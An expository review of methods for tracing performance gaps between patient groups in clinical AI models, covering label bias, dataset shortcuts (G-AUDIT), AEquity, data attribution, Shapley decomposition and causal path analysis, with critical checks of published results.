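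Parikh and colleagues next asked whether younger patients had more hard cases. Giving every age group 143 easy and 206 hard cases reduced the gap only to 0.036, so the number of hard cases explains little of it. They conclude that younger patients' tumours are harder to learn in some other way, and note that these tumours were on average 66% larger and varied more in size. Their conclusion is plausible, but they reached it mainly by elimination. They defined "hard" mostly by the quality of the machine's outline, and the hard cases may not all be equally hard. If experts also outline tumours less accurately in younger women, whose denser breast tissue can hide a tumour's edges, some of the gap may still come from the labels.

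In the last experiment, the team trained a model entirely on machine outlines and tested it against expert outlines. It scored lower for both groups than the model trained on expert outlines, but the younger group's score fell about twice as far, and the gap between the groups was 66% wider. With 349 patients in a group, each gap has a margin of error of about 0.03. The comparison between the models is more precise than that because they were tested on the same patients, but the study gives no confidence interval for the change in the gap. The finding matters because developers increasingly use one model's output to label the next model's training data.

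### Auditing labels without a better set

Most datasets have no expert version to compare with. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, look for suspect outlines using confident learning. They divide the images into several parts, train a model on all but one, and use it to predict the outlines in the part left out. They repeat this until every image has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its label. The software then finds the pixels where the model confidently predicts a different label from the annotator's. It divides the number of these pixels by the area inside at least one of the two outlines, and averages the results for each group. It also records the direction of the differences, which shows whether annotators tended to draw one group's outlines too large or too small.

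The researchers acknowledge that a disagreement may be the model's mistake. Errors that the model and annotators share are harder to notice. If annotators consistently draw outlines too small for one group, and the model can recognise that group from the image, it may learn to draw them too small as well, so its outlines would agree with theirs.

Automated diagnosis can also mistake a faulty model for faulty labels. Roy and colleagues report 12 runs in which their audit software, designed to distinguish the two, made this error. The result depended on which inputs the auditor had named beforehand as possible stand-ins for group membership. The researchers advise reading the result as a ranking of possible explanations, because real data often have several faults at once.

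Experts can instead check a small random sample from each group, but this is expensive, and small samples give wide margins of error. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) presents a method that combines a small labelled set with a much larger unlabelled one to estimate gaps between groups more precisely. The method reduces the number of labels an auditor needs, but those labels still have to be correct.

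### When nobody made the diagnosis

Underdiagnosis is the hardest case, because the missing patients don't appear in the records. An article from EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, describes how the US government used COVID-19 infection rates to distribute relief funding, although testing was much less common in poorer urban areas than in wealthy suburbs. An area with few tests would have few recorded infections and appear to need less help.

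Training on such records does not always harm the underdiagnosed group. In experiments on medical images, *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* relabelled a random 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy, trained models on the result and tested them on the correct labels. When the groups' images looked alike, the underdiagnosed group was mostly unharmed, because the model learned what the disease looked like from the other patients. The more easily a model could tell the groups apart, the more its accuracy fell for the underdiagnosed group. In experiments not specific to medicine, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that wrong labels harmed fairness more than having too few people from a group. Even with fairly few wrong labels, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave better results than including it.

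Both studies could measure the harm only because the researchers had introduced the errors themselves and kept the correct labels. A hospital would have to find the missing diagnoses, which it could do by testing a random sample of patients in each group who have no recorded diagnosis, whether or not anyone suspects they are ill. In the running example, testing 200 of the 873 patients without a diagnosis in group B would find about 15 with the outcome, and testing 200 in group A would find none.

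That approach suits a chronic disease with a cheap, safe test, such as diabetes. It is harder to justify when the test is a biopsy. If the outcome is five-year survival, the hospital may replace the model before the outcome is known. With a brief illness, staff have little time to test. MetroHealth's records show less sepsis among Black patients than among White patients, but a blood culture taken now cannot show whether someone had sepsis last year.

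## Tracing a gap to the training data

If the label proves sound, the next place to look for the source of a gap is the training data. The data may contain a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the disease. Or a model may learn less about one group than another because that group has fewer patients or more varied ones.

ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a shortcut in a collection of skin images from two clinics. One clinic mainly treated people at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general dermatology practice. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers in its photographs to track how lesions grew. A model trained on these images could learn to associate a camera or a ruler with cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*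 reports that another model learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with cancer and produced 40% more false positives on images that showed them.

A shortcut can create a gap if it is more common in one group than in another. In the running example, suppose the outcome is skin cancer and 600 of the 2,000 photos come from a specialist clinic with its own camera. Those 600 photos include 132 of the 205 cancers in group A but only 38 of the 127 in group B. If the model relies on the camera and flags 80% of the cancers in the specialist clinic's photos but 20% of the rest, it catches about 120 cancers in A and 48 in B. This matches the example's sensitivities of 59% and 38%, even though there is no gap between the groups within each clinic. Comparing the clinics can't show whether the model relied on the camera, because the specialist clinic may see more obvious cancers. Photographing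 the same moles with both cameras would show whether the camera changes the model's output.

### How G-AUDIT ranks possible shortcuts

G-AUDIT is a method for finding shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration introduced it in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), which npj Digital Medicine published in 2026. An auditor supplies the data that the model would receive, the label, and recorded attributes such as age, sex, clinic or year. G-AUDIT then scores each attribute on utility and detectability.

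Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, which measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a label that is positive in a share p of patients, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when p is 50%, and zero when everyone has the same label. In the skin cancer example, 16.6% of patients have cancer, so H is 0.648 bits. Knowing the clinic reduces this to 0.620 bits, because 28% of the specialist clinic's patients have cancer and only 12% of the general clinic's do. Knowing the patient's group, A or B, reduces it only to 0.640 bits. The clinic therefore has more than three times the utility of the group.

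G-AUDIT rescales the result so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1. It also adjusts for the number of categories, since an attribute with many categories will seem to predict the label partly by chance.

A model can exploit an attribute only if it leaves a trace in the model's input data. To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains a separate program to predict the attribute from those data. Each patient's prediction comes from a program trained only on other patients, as in the confident-learning check on labels. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and actual values. Attributes that score high on both measures carry the greatest risk.

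G-AUDIT calculates detectability differently depending on whether the disease affects the data or the data describe causes of the outcome. A skin cancer, for example, changes how the photo looks, so a program could predict the clinic fairly well just by recognising cancers, which are more common at the specialist clinic, even if the cameras left no trace. G-AUDIT prevents this by training separate programs on the malignant and benign images.

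Separating patients by outcome would be a mistake if the data describe causes of the outcome. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of wounds and disease, which can both lead to death. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had the disease. An analysis of only the patients who died would therefore find a link between wounds and disease even if the two are unrelated in patients generally, so in such cases G-AUDIT keeps all the patients together.

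Utility scores are hard to interpret, so the team added an optional test that translates them into a loss of AUC. The auditor adds an artificial shortcut to the images that is easy to detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position. At first the mark matches the label exactly. The auditor then lowers the mark's utility by adding or removing it on a random share of the images, and trains a model. One test set keeps the same relationship between mark and label, and another reverses it completely, so that every benign image has the mark and no malignant one does. The difference in AUC between the two test sets is an approximate upper limit on the harm from a real attribute with the same utility.

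### Skin images, clinical notes and intensive care

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, excluding those with missing attributes. The label indicated whether the lesion was malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
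| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width have nothing to do with cancer, but they can reveal which camera or clinic produced an image. They were easy to detect even though the team had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit. Age had fairly high utility but was much harder to detect in the images. It is also a risk factor for skin cancer, so a model that used it would not necessarily be flawed.

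The score of zero for skin colour could be falsely reassuring. It means that skin colour did not predict malignancy in these images, but a collection with only ten images of dark skin could also score zero. G-AUDIT detects attributes that predict the label, so it can miss that a group has too few patients for a model to learn from.

When the planted shortcut had the same utility as the top attributes, it reduced AUC by about 0.2 in the worst case. If half the images were malignant, a mark with a utility of 0.05 would match the label only about 63% of the time, so even a weak association can lower AUC substantially. But the test assumes that the association reverses completely in new patients, whereas a switch to smartphone photos would be more likely to remove it. The 0.2 loss is also measured across all patients, so an auditor can't use it to determine how much of a gap between two groups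 the shortcut explains.

The second dataset contained 5,201 short extracts from clinical notes, labelled for language that might stigmatise the patient. Its three tasks covered remarks about whether the patient was believable or stubborn, whether they followed medical advice, and how they looked and behaved. In the last two, the clinical specialty of the note had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. It was unclear whether the label shaped the text or the reverse, so the team calculated detectability both ways and found only small differences.

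A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups unequally. In these records, all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. An auditor who finds such a shortcut should check how it is distributed among patient groups, because G-AUDIT does not include that step.

The third dataset covered 34,386 intensive care patients, with 40 features and death as the label. Missing values were among the easiest attributes to detect, as expected, since the input encoded them as a special number. Several treatments were also highly detectable, including ventilators and drugs such as norepinephrine, which raises low blood pressure. Some attributes had enough utility to cause a worst-case AUC loss of about 0.2.

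Someone with medical knowledge has to interpret these scores. A patient on norepinephrine is usually very ill, so the drug is a sensible predictor of death. It becomes a shortcut if hospitals differ in how readily they give it and the model learns the hospital's prescribing practice instead of the patient's condition. G-AUDIT gives both cases the same score. Drenkow and colleagues describe G-AUDIT's results as hypotheses and say that experts must decide which attributes are legitimate.

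A high detectability score is not by itself evidence of harm. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found that the layers of a network that encoded race most weakly produced the largest performance gaps. Other shortcut detectors can also raise false alarms. In a test described in *ShortKit-ML*, three of 12 methods reported a shortcut in artificial data that had none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms but would have missed a real but weak shortcut, which only five methods detected.

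G-AUDIT can assess only attributes that someone has recorded. If a clinic puts rulers in its photos but nobody records which photos have them, the audit can detect the rulers only indirectly, through a recorded attribute such as the clinic. An auditor should therefore ask the staff who collected the data what differed between sites, and record those differences before running the audit.

### Estimating how hard each group is to learn

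AEquity is meant to help decide whether to change the label, collect more data from everyone, or collect more from one group. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, designed it to work on a small sample, typically less than 10% of the data.

The auditor takes equal numbers of patients from each group and passes their data through the early layers of an existing model, which turn each patient's data into a list of numbers. The auditor then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on those numbers. The software measures the reconstruction error at several sample sizes and fits a curve to the results. It calculates a value called AEq from the curve's second derivative, which describes how sharply the curve bends. AEq is the base-2 logarithm of a sample size,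 and a higher value suggests that the group is harder to learn and needs more or better data.

The auditor calculates AEq for each group separately and for both groups combined, then applies these rules:

- If the groups have different values for the same label, the label may represent them differently. The auditor compares the candidate labels and chooses the one with the smallest difference.
- If the combined value is lower than both separate values, the groups can learn from each other's data, and developers should collect equal amounts from each.
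- If the combined value is higher than either separate value, developers should collect more from the group with the higher value.

Gulamali and colleagues tried this on data from 1,024 patients in the study of the health-cost algorithm. Among patients classed as high-risk by total cost, AEq differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). Because the scale is logarithmic, that corresponds to about 39% more samples for one group than the other. When the team used active chronic conditions instead, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so they detected no difference. The AEquity results therefore supported using chronic conditions as the label, which the original study had also found to be fairer.

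This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case in which researchers already knew the answer. Among low-risk patients, AEq still differed significantly by race under all three labels the team tried, although the difference was smallest when the label was chronic conditions. A difference in AEq also does not always indicate bias, because one group's illnesses may really be more varied.

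Equal AEq values don't prove that a label is sound either. In the earlier example, staff overlooked a third of the real cases in group B at every score. The recorded cases would closely resemble the missed ones, so an autoencoder trained on the recorded cases would probably give nearly the same AEq as one trained on all of them. AEquity is better suited to detecting a label that selects a different kind of patient in each group, as cost did. It cannot replace independent evidence about health, which revealed the problem with the cost label.

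The team's third test used a US health survey to predict death, and its reported results don't fit the method's rules. For death within five years, AEq was 7.0 for White participants, 6.6 for Black participants and 7.0 for both together. Under the rules, developers should collect more data from White participants, whose AEq was higher, but the team prioritised Black participants. They report that AEquity reduced the gap in AUC by up to 80%, but they compared a five-year model trained on the new mix of data with a one-year model trained on the original mix. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the new data from the effect of changing the label.

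### Checking the chest X-ray results

The main claim for AEquity is that it reduced racial gaps in chest X-ray models by 29% to 96.5%. Gulamali and colleagues calculated AEq for nine findings, using data from 512 Black and 512 White patients. They used the results to choose a training set of 30,000 and compared it with one that followed the original mix. The table gives the AUCs for one type of network, a ResNet-50. The gap is the difference in AUC as a percentage, and a negative gap favours Black patients.

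| Finding | White patients: before, after | Black patients: before, after | Reported gap: before, after | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.68, 0.70 | 7.5, 3.8 | 49.4% |
| Atelectasis | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.64, 0.69 | 6.4, 0.6 | 90.6% |
| Oedema | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.79 | 5.0, 2.0 | 60.0% |
| Consolidation | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.65, 0.61 | 3.8, 2.8 | 29.0% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.64 | 3.8, 1.5 | 59.5% |
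| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.60, 0.61 | 3.6, 1.1 | 69.9% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.75, 0.76 | 1.9, 0.1 | 96.5% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.64, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.65 | 0.3, 0.2 | 35.0% |
| Opacity | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.71, 0.70 | −2.0, −0.8 | 61.2% |

The largest reduction, for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), closed a gap that was already under two per cent. The change for pleural effusion was a tenth of a point. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap narrowed, but AUC fell by about 0.04 in both groups. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for White patients (levelling down) and no better for Black patients. The model's performance on oedema improved in both groups, but the gap reversed direction.

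The best result was for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, where AUC for Black patients rose from 0.64 to 0.69 without loss for White patients. Detection of pneumothorax, where air leaks into the space around the lung, also improved for Black patients, but by less. Counting oedema, the intervention clearly helped Black patients for three of the nine findings.

The reported confidence intervals for the reductions are implausibly narrow. For pneumothorax, the interval runs from 49.3% to 49.5%, although the new AUC for Black patients could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.72. Some percentages are also hard to interpret. Among Black patients on Medicaid, the team reports a 33.3% reduction in the gap for the false negative rate and a 14.4% reduction for sensitivity. Each rate is 100% minus the other, so the two gaps must be equal in percentage points. The reductions can differ only if the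 team measured the gaps relative to the rates.

The team repeated the experiment with a vision transformer, a newer and larger type of network. It performed much better than the ResNet-50, with an AUC for pleural effusion of about 0.92, compared with 0.64 or 0.65. The gaps in this model barely changed. The largest gap, for pneumothorax, went from 0.074 to 0.070, and AUC fell slightly in both groups. For four findings, AEquity recommended keeping the original mix of patients, so nothing changed. AUC for Black patients rose clearly only for pneumonia, from 0.771 to 0.784.

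### Whether more data from a group would help

Developers can use data they already have to test AEquity's recommendation to collect more data from one group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, ran this kind of test on chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured handwritten digits. They started with a model trained on a random part of each dataset, then trained it further on 11 different mixes. The mixes were the same size, but one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

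The results varied widely. A model that detects fluid around the lungs performed equally well on older patients whether the additional training used only older patients or none. For skin images, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the additional training included none from that source. The first model had already been trained on some patients from every group, so these results don't show that a group can be left out of training altogether.

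Alloula and colleagues then tested common explanations for which groups benefit. They could not reliably predict the benefit from a group's scarcity in the original data, the model's poor performance on the group, or an uneven mix of positive and negative labels. For example, X-rays showing support devices made up less than 20% of the original training data, but adding more did not reduce the model's error on them.

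They propose that the benefit depends on how differently the model represents the groups internally. If ill patients from both groups have similar representations, and so do healthy patients, the model can apply what it learns from one group to the other. They measure the difference using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two groups in the share of patients whose representations fall within any one region. They prove that if this distance is small for both ill and healthy patients, changing the mix can change a group's accuracy only slightly. The proof covers only additional training of a network's last layer. In the experiments, the distance correlated with the benefit, and the team has preliminary evidence that it is a cause.

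If a gap persists however much the developers vary a group's share of the existing data, recruiting more patients from that group is unlikely to close it, and a hospital can avoid that expense. The cause is more likely to be the label, the inputs or the difficulty of the cases.

### Tracing a gap to individual training examples

A gap may also come from particular training examples, such as a batch of mislabelled images from one hospital. Data attribution estimates how the model's errors would change if developers removed those examples or gave them less weight. Developers could test this directly by removing an example, retraining the model and measuring the gap again, but doing this for each of 30,000 images would mean training 30,000 models.

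Influence functions give an approximate answer without retraining. For a training set of n examples, the estimated change in a group's average error after removing example z is

change in the group's error ≈ (1/n) × gᵀ C⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z describes how the error on example z changes with each of the model's weights, and g describes the same for the group's average error. The matrix C describes how steeply the total training error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Together, C⁻¹ and g_z give the shift in the weights when z is removed from the training set, and g converts that shift into a change in the group's error. *IFFair* (2025) adds up each training example's influence on all the patients in a group, then uses the totals to adjust how much each example counts in training.

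To estimate how removing an image would affect a gap, the auditor calculates the change in each group's average error and compares the two. Suppose removing an image would reduce group B's average error by 0.0003 and increase group A's by 0.0001. The gap would narrow by 0.0004. Removing another image might narrow it by the same amount solely by making predictions for A worse. An auditor should therefore examine both changes as well as the difference between them.

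The idea is old in statistics, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) cites Daryl Pregibon's 1981 work on diagnosing logistic regressions. The calculation is manageable for a model like Stanford's, which has 31 inputs. A neural network can have millions of weights, so the matrix C is enormous and researchers have to approximate it. The estimates can then be fragile. According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), several studies have examined this problem.

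That work also notes that adding up the influence of single examples misestimates the influence of the whole set. If a dataset contains two nearly identical mislabelled images, removing either one changes little because the other remains, but removing both could change a lot. This matters for bias because a suspect batch from one clinic may contain thousands of similar images.

A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts the model's output for one patient based on which examples are in the training set. Each training example has a coefficient, and the prediction is the sum of the coefficients for the examples included. A negative coefficient means that including the example makes the model less likely to get that patient right.

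In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) use these coefficients to find training examples that harm the worst-served group. They average the coefficients over each group's patients in a separate validation set. They then combine the group averages into one score for each training example, giving more weight to groups with larger errors, remove the examples with negative scores, and retrain.

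If group A's average error is 0.4 and B's is 0.9, D3M gives A a weight of 0.38 and B a weight of 0.62. A training example with an average coefficient of 0.2 for A and −0.3 for B then scores

0.38 × 0.2 + 0.62 × (−0.3) = −0.11

D3M would remove this example even though it helps group A. The method is designed to improve results for the worst-served group and can worsen them for others.

The team tested D3M on pictures and text, but not on medical data. One task was classifying photos of celebrities as old or young, using a training set with too many old men and young women. A model can do well on such data by relying partly on a person's sex, but it then makes more mistakes on old women and young men. D3M raised accuracy in the worst group from 56.7% to 75.6%. Reweighting the groups did equally well, but it required group labels for every training image. D3M required them only for the validation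 set, which would be useful in a hospital where many patients have no recorded race. On bird photos, D3M raised accuracy in the worst group from 57.9% to 87.2%, compared with 81.2% for reweighting.

These results are more convincing than influence estimates alone because the team retrained the models. The removed examples often had something in common, which would help an auditor find the source. If most of the harmful X-rays came from one machine or annotator, the hospital would know to investigate that machine or annotator.

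This method requires considerable computation. Jain and colleagues estimated the coefficients using 100 models, each trained on half the data, which is roughly equivalent to 50 full training runs. The software also has to calculate how the model's output changes with its weights for every training and validation example. This may be feasible for a small clinical model, but the method also requires the training data, which vendors seldom share with hospitals.

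Data attribution also depends on accurate labels in the validation set. Suppose developers correct the labels of some of group B's overlooked cases in the training data but not in the validation set. Training on the corrected examples would move the model's predictions away from the wrong validation labels, so attribution could identify those examples as harmful. Removing them would restore the original bias while appearing to reduce the gap.

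For most clinical models, attribution is most useful for choosing which examples to investigate. Developers can then retrain the model several times without the suspect examples, and several times without the same number of randomly chosen examples, because results vary between training runs. If the gap narrows only when the suspect examples are removed, and the model also makes fewer errors on patients in the worse-served group whose labels are reliable, this is strong evidence that those examples contribute to the gap.

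### Matching the finding to a remedy

Each of these findings suggests a remedy, which developers still need to test by retraining the model and measuring the gap in new patients.

| Finding | Remedy to try |
|---|---|
| An attribute has high utility and detectability but no medical connection to the disease | Collect or select data so that the attribute no longer predicts the label, and test on patients for whom the association is absent |
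| An attribute has high utility and detectability and a plausible medical connection | Keep it, but check that it means the same thing in each group and at each hospital |
| AEq differs between groups for the present label but not for another suitable one | Compare both labels with independent measures of health, and retrain on the better one |
| Combined AEq is lower than both separate values | Collect more data from both groups in equal amounts |
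| Combined AEq is higher than a separate value, and trials with existing data show that a larger share helps the worse-served group | Collect more data from that group |
| Changing a group's share of the training data makes no difference | Check the label, the inputs and the difficulty of the cases before recruiting more patients |
| Removing a particular set of training examples helps the worse-served group more than removing random ones | Inspect the set, correct any wrong labels, and remove or reweight what remains harmful |

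## Tracing a gap to the model's inputs

If neither the label nor the mix of training patients explains a gap, the auditor can examine the inputs. An input can cause a gap if staff or devices measure it less accurately in one group, or if the same value means different things in different patients. Race is the most disputed input, partly because including it can compensate for these faults in some models and worsen them in others.

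### Dividing a gap among inputs

Shapley values divide a patient's score among the model's inputs. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payment among people who earned it together. Suppose a model's average risk estimate is 10%. For a patient with low blood pressure and high blood lactate, the estimate would be 20% from blood pressure alone, 30% from lactate alone and 50% from both. Blood pressure adds 10 points if the software includes it first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 15 points. Lactate adds 20 or 30, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the 40-point difference between this patient's score and the average. With more inputs, the software averages over every possible order, or a sample of them.

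The auditor divides a gap among the inputs by averaging each input's Shapley values within each group and subtracting one average from the other. In the running example, the average score among patients who have the outcome is 0.42 in group A and 0.31 in group B. The differences for all the inputs add up to that gap of 0.11. If one blood test accounts for 0.08 of it, the auditor can investigate that test first.

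Dividing the gap among the inputs shows how the model calculates scores, but it doesn't explain why the inputs differ. The blood test might lower B's scores because B's patients are less ill, because the test is less accurate for them, or because staff order it too late to catch an abnormal result. A test result that the model never receives gets no share of the gap, even if the model misses ill patients in B because it lacks that result.

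If two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as two measures of kidney function, training may split the model's reliance between them arbitrarily. Deleting the one with the larger share and retraining may leave the gap unchanged, because the new model can rely on the other. The shares also depend on how the software fills in the inputs it leaves out. Values drawn at random from other patients can produce impossible combinations, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms. If the software draws values only from similar patients, an input that the model ignores can get a share because it is correlated with one that the model uses.

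### Equal scores for different reasons

A gap of zero can also hide differences between groups in how inputs affect the score. Suppose a model's score is the sum of contributions from two inputs, the number of past visits and an oxygen reading. Among patients who have the outcome, past visits contribute 0.3 more in group B than they do on average across all groups, and the oxygen reading contributes 0.3 less. These differences cancel, so the gap is zero. If the hospital then bought more accurate oxygen monitors and the −0.3 disappeared, B's scores would be 0.3 too high.

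Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, measure this with a cancellation ratio:

cancellation ratio = 1 − (size of the total difference) / (sum of the sizes of the separate differences)

In the example, the ratio is 1 − 0/0.6 = 1, which means complete cancellation. If the contributions were +0.3 and −0.1, the ratio would be 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

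The team trained image models with two penalties on top of the usual one for wrong predictions, one for differences between groups in the final score and one for differences in the separate contributions to it. They tested this on skin photographs, comparing men and women, and on eye scans for glaucoma, comparing Asian, Black and White patients. They combined the penalty on contributions with three existing penalties on scores and trained 960 models in all.

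Adding the penalty on contributions improved the available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness in all six comparisons, by 1.5% to 10.6% on the team's summary measure. The team also looked for the fairest model that was nearly as accurate as one trained without penalties. For skin images, the difference in error rates between the sexes fell from about 6 percentage points to about 4. For glaucoma, the difference between racial groups fell from 7.2–8.3 points to 6.1–7.2. The average of sensitivity and specificity changed by no more than 0.4 points. The cancellation ratio fell in every comparison, in one case from 0.74 to 0.35.

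Some of this improvement may come from having more models to choose from. The team tried 25 settings for each combined method but only five for each method that penalised scores alone, and they picked the fairest models using the test images. A better comparison would try the same number of settings for both kinds of method and select the models using images outside the test set.

The contributions also come from numbers inside the network, which a doctor can't interpret as "oxygen reading" or "past visits". A different set of internal numbers, with a different cancellation ratio, could produce the same scores. The method can therefore warn an auditor that equal scores rest on different evidence, but it can't identify a faulty measurement.

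### Marking some causal paths as unfair

An auditor needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, to ask why inputs differ. *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) sorts everything in a patient's record into four categories: the group (sex or race), the clinical record (diagnoses, drugs and tests), the outcome, and background factors (including other demographic details, existing illnesses and how often the patient sees a doctor).

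| Path from group to outcome | Name | What it could represent |
|---|---|---|
| Group → outcome | Direct effect | Doctors diagnose men and women differently when their records are alike |
| Group → clinical record → outcome | Indirect effect | Women have different heart attack symptoms, so their records look less typical |
| Group – background factors → outcome | Spurious effect | One group sees doctors less often |

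Suppose groups A and B in the running example have no background differences, and the model flags 8% of group B. If changing those patients' group to A while keeping their clinical records the same would raise the rate to 11%, the direct effect is 3 percentage points. If also changing their records to what they would have been in group A would raise it to 20%, the indirect effect is the other 9 points.

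The procedure has five steps. Developers first choose the outcome and the groups, then estimate the three effects in the patient data. They train an ordinary model and estimate the same effects in its predictions. Next, they decide which paths are unfair, based on the sizes of the effects and on research about the disease. Finally, they try several ways of weakening those paths and compare the results.

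Kashyap and colleagues used records of about 5.3 million patients from a New York medical centre and 25 million people on Medicaid. They predicted heart attacks, lupus, type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia in patients already at risk. The table gives the size of the direct effect in percentage points, with the AUC in brackets. "Fair resampling" trains a model to have as little of the chosen effect as possible.

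| Disease | Group more likely to get the diagnosis or flag | Patient data | Ordinary model | Model without race or sex | Fair resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Men | 0.3 | 7.3 (0.81) | 5.8 (0.81) | 0.7 (0.81) |
| Lupus | Women | 0.2 | 3.8 (0.63) | 8.9 (0.73) | 2.2 (0.70) |
| Type 2 diabetes | Black patients | 1.4 | 3.3 (0.72) | 4.7 (0.72) | 2.0 (0.74) |
| Schizophrenia | Black patients | 1.8 | 12.0 (0.76) | 1.4 (0.76) | 0.8 (0.73) |

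The direct effect was larger in every ordinary model than in the data, and Kashyap and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models make bias worse. The comparison may exaggerate the change, because the effect in the data is a difference in diagnosis rates, while the effect in the model is a difference in the rates at which it flags patients. If a model flags many more patients than fall ill, as is common for a rare disease, a similar relative difference will be many more percentage points.

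A model that doesn't use race or sex as inputs can't have a direct effect of either, because changing only a patient's race or sex leaves its output the same. The 8.9 points for lupus must therefore be an estimation error, probably because the team estimated effects using only the features that best predicted the outcome, while the features they left out still carried information about sex. Developers could check their own estimation method on a model without these inputs, where the direct effect should be zero.

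The team had reason to simplify the records. In simulated data with 750 features and 100,000 patients, estimates of the direct effect were off by 32% on average, and keeping only the most predictive fifth of the features reduced this error to 11%. But with 1,250 features, the same step increased the error from 10% to 32%.

Indirect effects were harder to remove without making predictions worse. For heart attacks, the indirect effect was 15 points in the ordinary model and about 11 after fair resampling. Dropping the features that differed most between men and women reduced it to 3 points but lowered the AUC from 0.81 to 0.70. For diabetes, penalising all three effects during training nearly eliminated the direct and indirect effects, and the AUC was 0.69. No method was best for all four diseases.

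All these estimates depend on assumptions that no one can test with the records alone. The graph has to include everything that affects both the clinical record and the outcome, but the number of visits is only a rough stand-in for income, trust in doctors and access to care. The graph also treats visits as background rather than as a consequence of race, so if discrimination causes some patients to visit less, the method will count that harm as spurious. Nobody can observe the record that a Black patient would have had as a White patient, or be sure what it would mean for that patient to have been White.

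Deciding which paths are unfair requires a further judgement. Kashyap and colleagues chose to reduce the direct effect of sex for lupus, citing an experiment in which clinicians were less likely to diagnose it in men than in women with identical symptoms. But lupus is more common in women, so removing the whole effect would also remove a legitimate difference in risk.

### Inputs that are less accurate for some patients

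*Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that pulse oximeters work less well for Black patients largely because manufacturers developed them using data from mostly White patients. Suppose an oximeter reads 93% when a patient's true blood oxygen level is 89%. A deterioration model that learned mainly from patients with accurate readings will treat 93% as fairly safe. Shapley values would show that the oxygen reading lowers this patient's risk score, just as they would for a healthier patient whose true level is 93%.

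To find the fault, the auditor can compare oximeter readings with oxygen levels in arterial blood samples taken at the same time, separately for patients with lighter and darker skin. Adding race to the model might correct the average error but not each patient's, because skin colour varies widely among people of the same race. A more accurate oximeter would help each patient, as well as staff who use its readings without a model.

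Records can be less complete for poorer patients. At a Mayo Clinic children's practice in Minnesota, asthma severity was missing from the records of 41% of children in the lowest quarter of a housing-based measure of wealth and 24% of the others. Two models that predict asthma attacks were also less accurate for the poorer children. Among children who went on to have an attack, one model identified 38% of the poorer children and 59% of the better-off children.

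The missing entries may have contributed to this gap, but the evidence is thin. Only eight of the poorer children in the test set had an attack, so the 38% represents three children. Severity wasn't one of the model's five inputs, so missing severity entries could at most be a sign that other parts of the record were poorly recorded too. A direct test would be to delete the same kinds of entries from better-off children's records and check whether the model became equally inaccurate for them.

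An input can also be less informative for one group without being missing. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied family history of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southern United States. Black participants were less likely than White ones to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), although they were slightly more likely to develop the cancer. A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among White participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* similarly reports that family history was chosen as a predictor for European American patients but not for African American patients.

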